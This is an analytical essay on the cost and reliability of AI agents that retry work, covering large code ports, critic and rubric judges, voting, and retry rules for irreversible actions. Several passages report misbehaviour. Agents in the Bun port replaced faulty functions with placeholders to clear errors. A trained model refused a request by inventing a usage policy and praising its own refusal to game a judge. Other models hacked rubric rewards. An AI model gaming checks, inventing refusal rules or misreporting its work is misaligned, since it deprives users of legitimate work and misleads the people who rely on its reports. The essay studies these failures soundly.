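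With hundreds of separate tests, each agent could pick a different failure to fix. But building the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini therefore compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by moving some of those files back to GCC. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

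The kernel build bears on the dispute over whether agents do well on such projects because the results are easy to check or because the work is easy to split up. The build was easy to check from the start, but the agents could share the work only after Carlini found a test that also divided it. His account doesn't show whether a single agent would have got the kernel to build without that test.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though it relied on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 machines. The programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking features that already worked, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. In a review quoted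 by the developer Simon Willison, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation.

Carlini had also given the task to earlier models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, so even good test suites left out much of what a compiler needs to do.

### Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its Zig code had memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects most code with such errors, so porting Bun to Rust would also give its developers a stricter checker for future work.

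Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for translating Zig into Rust, then tested the process on three files. For all 1,448 files, he ran a loop in which one agent translated the code, two reviewed it for errors and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning. Up to about 64 agents worked at once.

None of the new code worked at first. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents cleared some of them by replacing faulty functions with placeholders instead of fixing them. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

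Then the agents worked on getting Bun's tests to pass. The tests are written in TypeScript and test Bun from outside, so the same tests work on both the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the code.

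He credits the tests, the AI reviewers and his practice of correcting the agents' instructions instead of their code. The agents used many rounds of feedback, but without a comparison, nobody can tell how much the number of rounds contributed to the success.

The port introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's developers have since fixed. One came from a line that both checked a result and updated a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the list was updated only in the developers' test version. The new release also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the old one. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed the change.

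Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If each works 2,000 hours a year, the $165,000 in tokens comes to about $27 per hour of human work replaced. That is far more than the 37 cents to $3.14 per hour for gotree on MirrorCode, although both figures depend on rough guesses about human time. The $165,000 is also based on list prices, and no customer paid it, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

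### GitHub's rewrite, one component at a time

The Copilot runtime runs GitHub's Copilot agents and handles their tools and calls to the model. Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led its move to Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub's team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, whereas Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once. Because the team released the new code gradually, users could expose faults before the port was finished.

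InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated testing and human review among the methods, and reports 128 pull requests (proposed code changes), averaging more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

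Toub said the work took around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two. If his time is valued at $120 an hour, three 40-hour weeks come to $14,400, so the tokens cost about eight times as much as his time. That figure doesn't include his teammates' time.

### Proofs and the statements people must check

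Even Bun's million-plus assertions check only chosen cases, while a proof in Lean covers every case that its statement describes. Of all kinds of work, machine-checked mathematics therefore comes closest to having a perfect checker. In 2026 agents used Lean on a large scale, and *Automatic Textbook Formalization* describes one such project.

Nobody has to trust the agent or read the proof, however many attempts it took, unless there is a bug like the one Lean's developers fixed in July.

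People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended, and small conventions can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, for example, so Lean defines $3-5$ as 0. This has two consequences for someone who forgets the convention:

- Lean will accept a proof that $a-b$ is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic.
- No agent can prove that $(a-b)+b=a$ for all natural numbers, which is true in ordinary arithmetic. In Lean it fails whenever $b$ is larger than $a$, so retrying would be useless.

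Impossible conditions cause similar trouble. Lean will accept a proof that every natural number below zero is prime, because no such numbers exist.

If an agent defines a concept incorrectly in the first chapter of a textbook, Lean may still accept dozens of later theorems that are correct but about the wrong thing. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and statements, though this is usually much less work than reading the proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state, but its proof fills more than a hundred pages.

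The agent must also not be able to change the statement while it searches for a proof. If it writes both the statement and the proof, a loop that stops at the first accepted proof will favor statements that are easy to prove, including ones weaker than intended. A person can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance. Someone should also check which axioms the proof uses, because an agent could add an axiom that assumes the result.

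### Why published successes are a poor sample

All but the compiler were rewrites, which agents can check against the old program. Engineer's Codex warns, however, that such rewrites tend to miss the old program's hidden behavior. With a new product, nobody can run an earlier version to find out how a feature should work or whether it should exist.

Developers of the Ladybird web browser used the same advantage when they moved part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. They required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took about two weeks and produced 25,000 lines. The developer in charge, quoted by Willison (2026), describes steering the agents with hundreds of small prompts, far more supervision per line than Sumner's agents received.

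The token bills also leave out the cost of building the checker. Bun has 60,624 tests on one version of Linux alone. If each took ten minutes to write, writing them all took about 10,000 hours, while Sumner's estimate for porting Bun by hand comes to about 6,000. The tests did much to make the port possible, and a company without such tests would have to write them first or attempt a port without them.

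People are also less likely to publish failures. Twenty success stories could come from 20 attempts or from 200, and readers would see the same 20 posts. Carlini, Sumner and Toub all worked for companies that sell the agents they used. Their projects show that agents can do such work, but like Greenblatt's own trials, they can't show how often agents succeed. The bills for the compiler and Bun include failed attempts within each project, but the true cost per completed project would also include money spent on projects that other people abandoned.

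### How companies responded to token bills

Most companies' bills come from many engineers using agents every day. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber had spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging their use with a leaderboard that ranked teams by usage. Ranking by usage rewards a team as much for an agent loop that never finishes as for one that does useful work. Uber's chief operating officer, Macdonald, said the spending was harder to justify without a direct link to useful features.

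Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool. Willison (2026), citing Bloomberg's report of the limit, calls it a rational response and calculates that an engineer using two tools could still spend $36,000 a year. The Bun port cost as much as 110 of these monthly allowances. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had also reduced its cost per token.

Other companies changed suppliers or prices. Microsoft reportedly began canceling most of its direct Claude Code licenses in May and moving engineers to GitHub's Copilot. GitHub switched 4.7 million Copilot users to token-based credits, so customers who run long loops now pay more of the cost of running them.

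A monthly cap is a crude way to decide when agents should stop, because it doesn't depend on a task's value or the marginal cost of completing it. It may stop a valuable task late in the month after allowing a hopeless one early on. But it is simple to enforce, and nobody has to put a value on every task.

### The company that doubled its pull requests

Researchers can only find out what companies get for this money by counting everyone's work, not just the successes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. Developers had no spending limit for AI tools.

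The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero, although the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

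The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Developers therefore didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, but people were checking a smaller share of the work. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times while pull requests roughly tripled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with comments from human reviewers fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, so a steady reversal rate is weaker evidence of quality when people look less closely. He and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal rate also does not capture defects that nobody reverses or code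 that is hard to maintain.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so the study can't show whether the age of the code caused the difference. The successful rewrites also started from old code, but an agent porting a program can compare its work with the original, which often isn't possible when adding a feature to old code.

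Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. In April, Claude Code cost about $19 per pull request. If the extra spending caused all of the extra pull requests, each extra one cost about $45. The true cost was higher, because these figures leave out another AI tool, the developers' time and the extra reviewing.

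### More code, but few extra releases

A pull request is still only a step toward software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed AI's effect through the later steps, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work on their own:

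| Measure | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

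$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the amount of code and $H$ the human work needed to turn it into a release. Both start at 1, and so does $Y$. If $X$ rises to 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, a company that has already made code plentiful gains far more from speeding up review and release than from running more agents.

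The number of new apps also rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, such as most of Uber's. It also combines all kinds of AI coding work, with and without good tests, so it can't show whether projects with strong checkers turn more of their extra code into releases.

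## Substitutes for an automatic checker

Most work has nothing like Bun's 60,000 tests. No program can decide whether a market report is sound or a web page looks good, so an operator who wants an agent to try again needs some other way to judge the work, usually a second model. That model can criticize the work and send it back, write tests for it, or score it against a list of requirements. The operator can also have the agent make several attempts and see where they agree, which requires no judge.

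### A critic that sends the work back

When the agent marks its work as finished, a second model, the critic, starts with an empty context. It reads the task and the agent's changes, tests the result itself and lists the faults it finds. The agent then revises its work.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of checking coding agents' work, using seven models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. They used the benchmarks' own tests only to grade the final result. Four of the designs had a critic, which was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model. These four raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and cost at most 25% more. Designs that stopped the agent from finishing and told it to keep checking its own work cost 48% to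 76% more, and the best of them gained about 6 points on each benchmark.

A critic can help by testing cases the agent overlooked. In a task to replace COBOL code with Python, the agent's program passed all the agent's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the new program wrote a minus sign, which the original format leaves out. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed.

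More reviewing helped on Terminal-Bench, but with falling returns. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Reviewing | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per extra success, compared with one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 | – |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 | $7.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 | $4.80 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 | $4.80 |
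| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 | $8.80 |

Using four critics at once costs less than four rounds because the agent gets all the comments together and revises only once. The third and fourth rounds together cost about $32 per extra success, but this figure is very rough because the 0.5-point gain is only about three more successful runs.

The averages also hide large differences between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. These percentages fit 84 runs per model, so Kimi's drop is only two runs and may well be chance. But reopening finished work can do harm. When the researchers told Kimi to recheck a deployment task, it published some test content, left it there and failed.

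Zhang and colleagues also tested whether critics help with work that people grade. They had agents build 18 visual products, such as playable games and a lamp configurator, and raters from a company team compared versions without knowing which method had produced them. Versions revised after a critic's review won more comparisons than they lost, by 13 to 24 points, while just telling the agent to check its work did not help. On these products, the critic did better when it saw only the agent's changes than when it also saw the full record of the run, although the full record helped on Terminal-Bench.

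### Tests written by a model

A model can also write the checker. It has to do so before anyone has attempted the task, so it has few right and wrong results to try the checker on. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, a different team, built a system for this, which works as follows:

1. Veritas gives a coding agent the task, the starting files and a list of the evidence that the checker will have, such as the final files or a record of the conversation.
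2. If the evidence includes the conversation, the agent looks up rules that the task leaves unstated. An airline's free baggage allowance may depend on membership, for example.
3. The agent writes the checker, following principles such as judging results and not methods.
4. Veritas runs the checker on a result that it knows to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files. If the checker crashes or accepts this result, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

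If the final files or database contradict the conversation, the checker must go by the files or database, because an agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it.

The team compared the checkers' verdicts with those of official tests that it had screened for faults. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that agree and $p_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A missing verdict counted as a wrong one. The last column translates Veritas's kappa into a plain percentage for a set in which half the results are correct:

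| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary agent programs | Verdicts that would agree with Veritas's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 89% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 | 86% |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 | 73% |

The team designed the system using tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, so the two lower scores better indicate how it would do on new kinds of work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex wrote better checkers than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the team could compare them, so Veritas's extra machinery may not help every model.

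When the checkers were wrong, they were usually too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. Like the hidden tests for the pyreverse task, an overly strict checker can make retrying useless.

Writing more checks can make a checker less reliable. If a result must pass 20 independent checks and each wrongly fails 3% of correct results, the checker accepts only 54% of correct results. When the team removed the guiding principles on τ²-bench, the agent wrote more checks and kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25. The same agent program without any of Veritas's additions reached 0.56.

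Most of the results in the test were artificial, such as a reference solution, an empty attempt or a solution with one file corrupted. Real attempts may be harder to judge. The team has also not yet used the checkers in a loop where an agent keeps trying to satisfy them.

### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric is a list of requirements for one piece of work. A judge, usually a model, marks each requirement as met or unmet, and the score is

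$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $s_k$ is 1 if the work meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the weight of that requirement.

Evidence about a long agent run can be hard to find. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report. After 51 recorded events, the agent replies only that it has updated the report. The report lists Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48, a discrepancy that a judge can't detect from the reply alone.

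The Sauron system first groups requirements that depend on the same evidence. For each group, a model searches the final files and the record of the run and makes specific claims, citing a source for each. A separate check compares every claim with its source. Sauron accepts a verdict only if confirmed claims support it, and it marks a requirement as unmet if it can't decide within its budget.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, for which people had judged whether 2,586 requirements were met. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron's verdicts differed from people's on only 65 requirements. It found 97% of the unmet requirements, and people agreed with 94% of the requirements it marked as unmet. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next best system and 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's final response. Judging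 a run cost about $3 with Sauron and 76 cents with the judge that read only the final response.

In another test, the researchers planted faults in some runs, including false claims of success. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The best rival with the same record detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%, so access to the record was not enough by itself to match Sauron.

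Giving Sauron the whole record to read tripled the cost but raised F1 by only 0.01. Removing the check on claims cut the cost by 40% but lowered F1 by 0.03. Like Veritas's checkers, Sauron tended to be too strict. In 48 of its 65 disagreements with people, it applied a requirement more literally than they did.

These results also depend on the rubric, which had 26 requirements per run on average. In a test without such specific lists, Sauron looked for 21 general types of error in other agents' runs. Of the errors that people had marked, it identified both the place and the type of 44% in question-answering runs but only 10% in programming runs. A good judge can therefore grade long runs about as people do if somebody has already worked out what matters, but it is much worse at finding unexpected faults.

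### Agreement among several attempts

Voting needs no judge. The agent makes several separate attempts and the operator takes the most common answer. In the simplest case a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $p$. The chance that the majority is right then depends on which side of one half $p$ lies:

| Attempts | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
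| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More attempts therefore help on questions where the right answer is the most common one, and hurt on questions where a particular wrong answer is more common. If a set contains equal numbers of these two kinds of question, its accuracy stays at 50% however many answers are put to the vote. This is why voting in Brown and colleagues' experiments improved little beyond about 100 answers.

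Voting also requires answers that the operator can compare. The operator can check whether two numbers match, or run two programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, but two market reports will almost never be identical. A model could decide whether the reports agree, but that again relies on a judge that can make mistakes.

Attempts by the same model may all misread a task in the same way, so strong agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. A panel of different judges is also likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many requirements as a strong one, but the two made each type of mistake in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that did only one of two required things.

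### When a judge steers the search

A judge can also score attempts before they are complete. At each step, the model writes several continuations, the judge scores them, and the model continues from only the highest-scoring ones. This avoids wasting tokens on hopeless attempts, but a wrong score can eliminate a good attempt before it produces an answer.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this method's coverage with that of plain repeated sampling, in which every attempt runs to the end. The guided search had higher coverage with one final answer per problem, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, but lower coverage with 32 answers, by about 5 to 30 points. In 77% to 89% of the failures they analyzed, the judge had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

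Suppose the judge keeps at least one good partial solution 95% of the time at each of ten steps. The guided search then succeeds at most 60% of the time. If a plain attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, the guided search is far better than a single attempt, but 18 plain attempts are more likely to produce at least one success. A larger guided search doesn't help if the judge keeps making the same mistakes.

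The models in this experiment had 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, and a better judge would keep its advantage for longer. The disadvantage was largest on hard problems and on kinds of problem the judge had not seen in training. Those are also the problems where an operator most wants help with the search. Yu and colleagues got better results when they relied less on the judge.

### Training against a rubric or a judge

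A company can also replace the automatic pass or fail in RLVR with a judge's score, so that training rewards a model for essays, medical advice or research plans that the judge scores highly. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, mixing checkable problems with rubric-graded questions has worked better than using either alone.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. A model first extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model being trained wrote plans without seeing these requirements, and a frozen copy of its original version graded the plans against them. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the study, preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's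 for 70% of the goals.

This shows that gains from rubric training can carry over to human judgment. However, the experts only compared written plans, and nobody tested which plans led to better research. The researchers also had to impose a strict length limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments, and a longer plan is more likely to mention something on the judge's list.

Without such care, training can give a model credit that stronger models would not. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models grade the same answers. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the leading models' score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers also checked the requirements that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three leading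 models rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

A strong judge can't make up for a poor rubric, though. When leading models judged medical answers with the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way in which it could mislead.

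Training for too long can undo earlier gains. In Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge's score for science answers peaked at 67.5% and then fell by more than 21 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. The researchers tried ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step to keep the model from relying on the same trick every time. With about half the requirements dropped, the final score was around 53% instead of 46%. The peak was only about two points higher than without dropout, so stopping in time would provide much of the same benefit. The stronger judge's scores can show when to stop, but that judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

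Even the stronger judge can give high scores to bad answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared training judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. When a model was trained with a non-reasoning judge, its scores from the stronger judge used for evaluation soon began to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very highly, but one did so by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then praising its own refusal. The researchers had already tried to guard the judges against answers designed to win high scores.

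The same trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. With it, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative writing comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. A person who had asked for a story would be very unlikely to accept a refusal. Ratings from model judges alone are therefore much weaker evidence of improvement than a comparison by people, such as the one in Goel and colleagues' study.

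Real judges have many weaknesses, so it is often hard to tell which one a model has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them.

### Will judgment catch up?

Many researchers expect models' judgment to improve more slowly than skills that a program can check. A test suite gives feedback in minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a research idea is good, and even peer reviewers often can't tell how important it will be. If model judges are too easy to fool, developers have nothing to replace this slow feedback in training.

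One researcher argues that pass-or-fail verdicts make progress on such work look slower than it is. The researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the experiment, a small image classifier has to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

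The researcher also listed 14 requirements for a correct version, and the number that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, even though almost every attempt failed until GPT-5 and the ability seemed to appear suddenly. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hard parts. o1 was the first to build a real search procedure for the players. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned the opponents into partners. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

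A long list of requirements can easily produce such a jump. If a model has an 80% chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, independently of the others, it meets all of them 4% of the time. That rises to 23% if the chance for each requirement is 90%, and to 75% if it is 98%. Someone who counted only complete successes would miss most of the progress from zero to 80% on each requirement.

The researcher also thinks the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because all the attempts would have been so poor that a checker would have scored them almost the same. Some tasks that seem uncheckable today may likewise become checkable once models can produce partly correct work.

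The argument is convincing about how to measure progress, but less convincing about judgment. Reproducing this experiment takes about 500 lines of code, and someone who knew the right design could list everything it needed. Nobody can write such a list for choosing a research question whose answer is unknown. The test also covers only one task, from a paper that the models may have been trained on.

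Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested judgment more directly by giving models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

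They measured how much computing a model's experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, measured relative to the experts', have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without the same speed-up. Both trends can be true, because a slightly better score can take a lot more computing to reach. If a researcher needs ten times as much computing to score 0.2 higher, they would need about three times as much to match a model that scores 0.1 higher than they do with the same computing. How quickly judgment is improving therefore depends partly on how it is measured.

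The models were still worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found no element that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' solutions either, so 40 hours on one graphics processor may not be enough to invent something new.

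Solutions to TasteVal's problems are also much easier to check than most research. Scoring one usually takes under ten minutes, and the model can use the score to plan its next experiment. When the researchers hid the scoring method and the scores on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. An older model's fell by a similar proportion. These drops could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts didn't work under the harder conditions. When scoring was hidden, both models built their own tests, but the older model's often predicted the real scores poorly.

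TasteVal doesn't measure how well a model chooses which problem to work on, since every run starts from a problem somebody has already picked. It also excludes coordination with other researchers and the very large experiments that leading AI companies run. Models may therefore be improving faster at designing experiments than at deciding what is worth studying.

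## Deciding when to retry if checking is costly or mistakes last

Every substitute for an automatic checker costs money or makes mistakes, and most do both. The stopping rule from the mathematics of retrying does not account for either problem. It allows another attempt whenever a completion is worth more than its marginal cost, and it assumes that checking is free and that the result arrives before the next attempt. Huang notes that the rule and its costs change if the result comes late or never.

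### When checking costs more than trying

Suppose an attempt costs $c$, checking it costs $v$, and it succeeds with probability $p$. With a perfect checker, a success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and each of them needs a check. A success therefore costs

$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

An agent that succeeds 25% of the time needs four attempts on average to succeed once. At $1 per attempt with a free automatic checker, a success costs $4. If an engineer who earns $120 an hour has to spend 25 minutes reviewing each attempt, each review costs $50 and a success costs $204, of which $200 is for review.

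| Chance of success per attempt | Cost of a success with a free checker | Cost of a success with $50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20.00 | $1,020 |
| 25% | $4.00 | $204 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $102 |
| 75% | $1.33 | $68 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $57 |

Raising the success rate from 25% to 75% saves $2.67 per success when checking is free and $136 when a person reviews each attempt for $50. Expensive reviews therefore favor one careful attempt over many cheap ones. Suppose a better model with a larger token budget costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time. With a free checker, each success costs $27, compared with $4 for the cheap agent. With $50 reviews, each success costs $93, compared with $204 for the cheap agent. The better model costs less per success when a review costs more than $8.50.

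Checks can also be slow. If a free check takes a day, the cheap agent needs an average of four days and $4 to succeed by making one attempt at a time. Running four attempts at once also costs $4 and has a 68% chance of producing a success after one day. But if a person does the checking, they may have to read all four attempts.

### When a wrong result does harm

Now let a correct result be worth $V$ and a false pass cost $L$, and suppose the checker accepts every correct result and a share $f$ of wrong ones. An attempt is worth making if

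$$pV > c + v + (1-p)fL.$$

The last term is the average loss from wrong results that get through.

Suppose a correct result is worth $20, and the $1 agent has a free checker that passes 10% of wrong results. If false passes do no harm, each attempt earns $5 on average, before subtracting its $1 cost. If each false pass costs $100, perhaps because a customer receives someone else's refund, false passes cost an average of $7.50 per attempt, and the agent loses $3.50 per attempt overall. Every further attempt has the same expected loss, so the best number of attempts is zero. Attempts are worth making only if a false pass costs less than about $53.

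Without a checker, every wrong result gets through, so the same agent would have to be right 84% of the time on its first attempt to be worth running.

If tasks differ in difficulty, $p$ in the rule is the average chance of success among the tasks still open. In the earlier example, half the tasks had a 90% chance of success and half had 10%, completing a task was worth $6c$, and the best limit was two attempts. If the checker passes 5% of wrong results, the best limit drops to one attempt when a false pass costs more than about $2c$, and to zero when a false pass costs more than $80c$. A second attempt also isn't worthwhile if a check costs as much as an attempt, because the attempt and its check together cost $2c$ and return $1.08c$ on average.

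To apply the rule, an operator has to estimate both the false-pass rate and the damage. False-pass rates differed so much between the studies of hidden tests and human reviewers that a figure from someone else's benchmark is a poor guess. But a rough estimate of the damage may be enough. In the refund example, an operator who is sure that a wrong refund costs well over $53 doesn't need a more exact figure.

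### Actions that an agent can't simply repeat

So far, we have assumed that a rejected attempt costs only money. That is true of a draft, which the agent can throw away, but not of an email to a customer, a bank transfer or the deletion of a file that has no backup. Checking these actions afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. If a failed attempt does damage $D$ even when the checker catches it, the right-hand side of the rule gains another term, $(1-p)D$.

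An agent may also not know whether its first attempt worked. Suppose it requests a payment, the payment goes through, and the network loses the reply. The agent gets the same timeout error it would get if the request had never arrived. If this happens to 2% of requests, an agent that always retries will make about 20 duplicate payments for every 1,000 it intends to make.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy in simulated business software. In one task, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The simulator injected four kinds of fault:

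- The action goes through, but the agent gets a timeout error.
- The action goes through, but the change takes a while to appear.
- Only part of the action goes through.
- Someone else changes the same record first.

One version of the agent retried failed calls without checking first. The other read the record's current state and retried only if the action had clearly not happened. Each of its requests also carried an idempotency key, a label that lets a service detect and ignore repeated requests.

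Under the heaviest faults, blind retries duplicated an action in 72% of runs. Checking first cut this to 20% and raised the share of runs that completed the task from 64% to 100%. In a second task, recording an invoice, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%. Checking can't remove every duplicate, because the records may be out of date and not yet show an action that has already happened.

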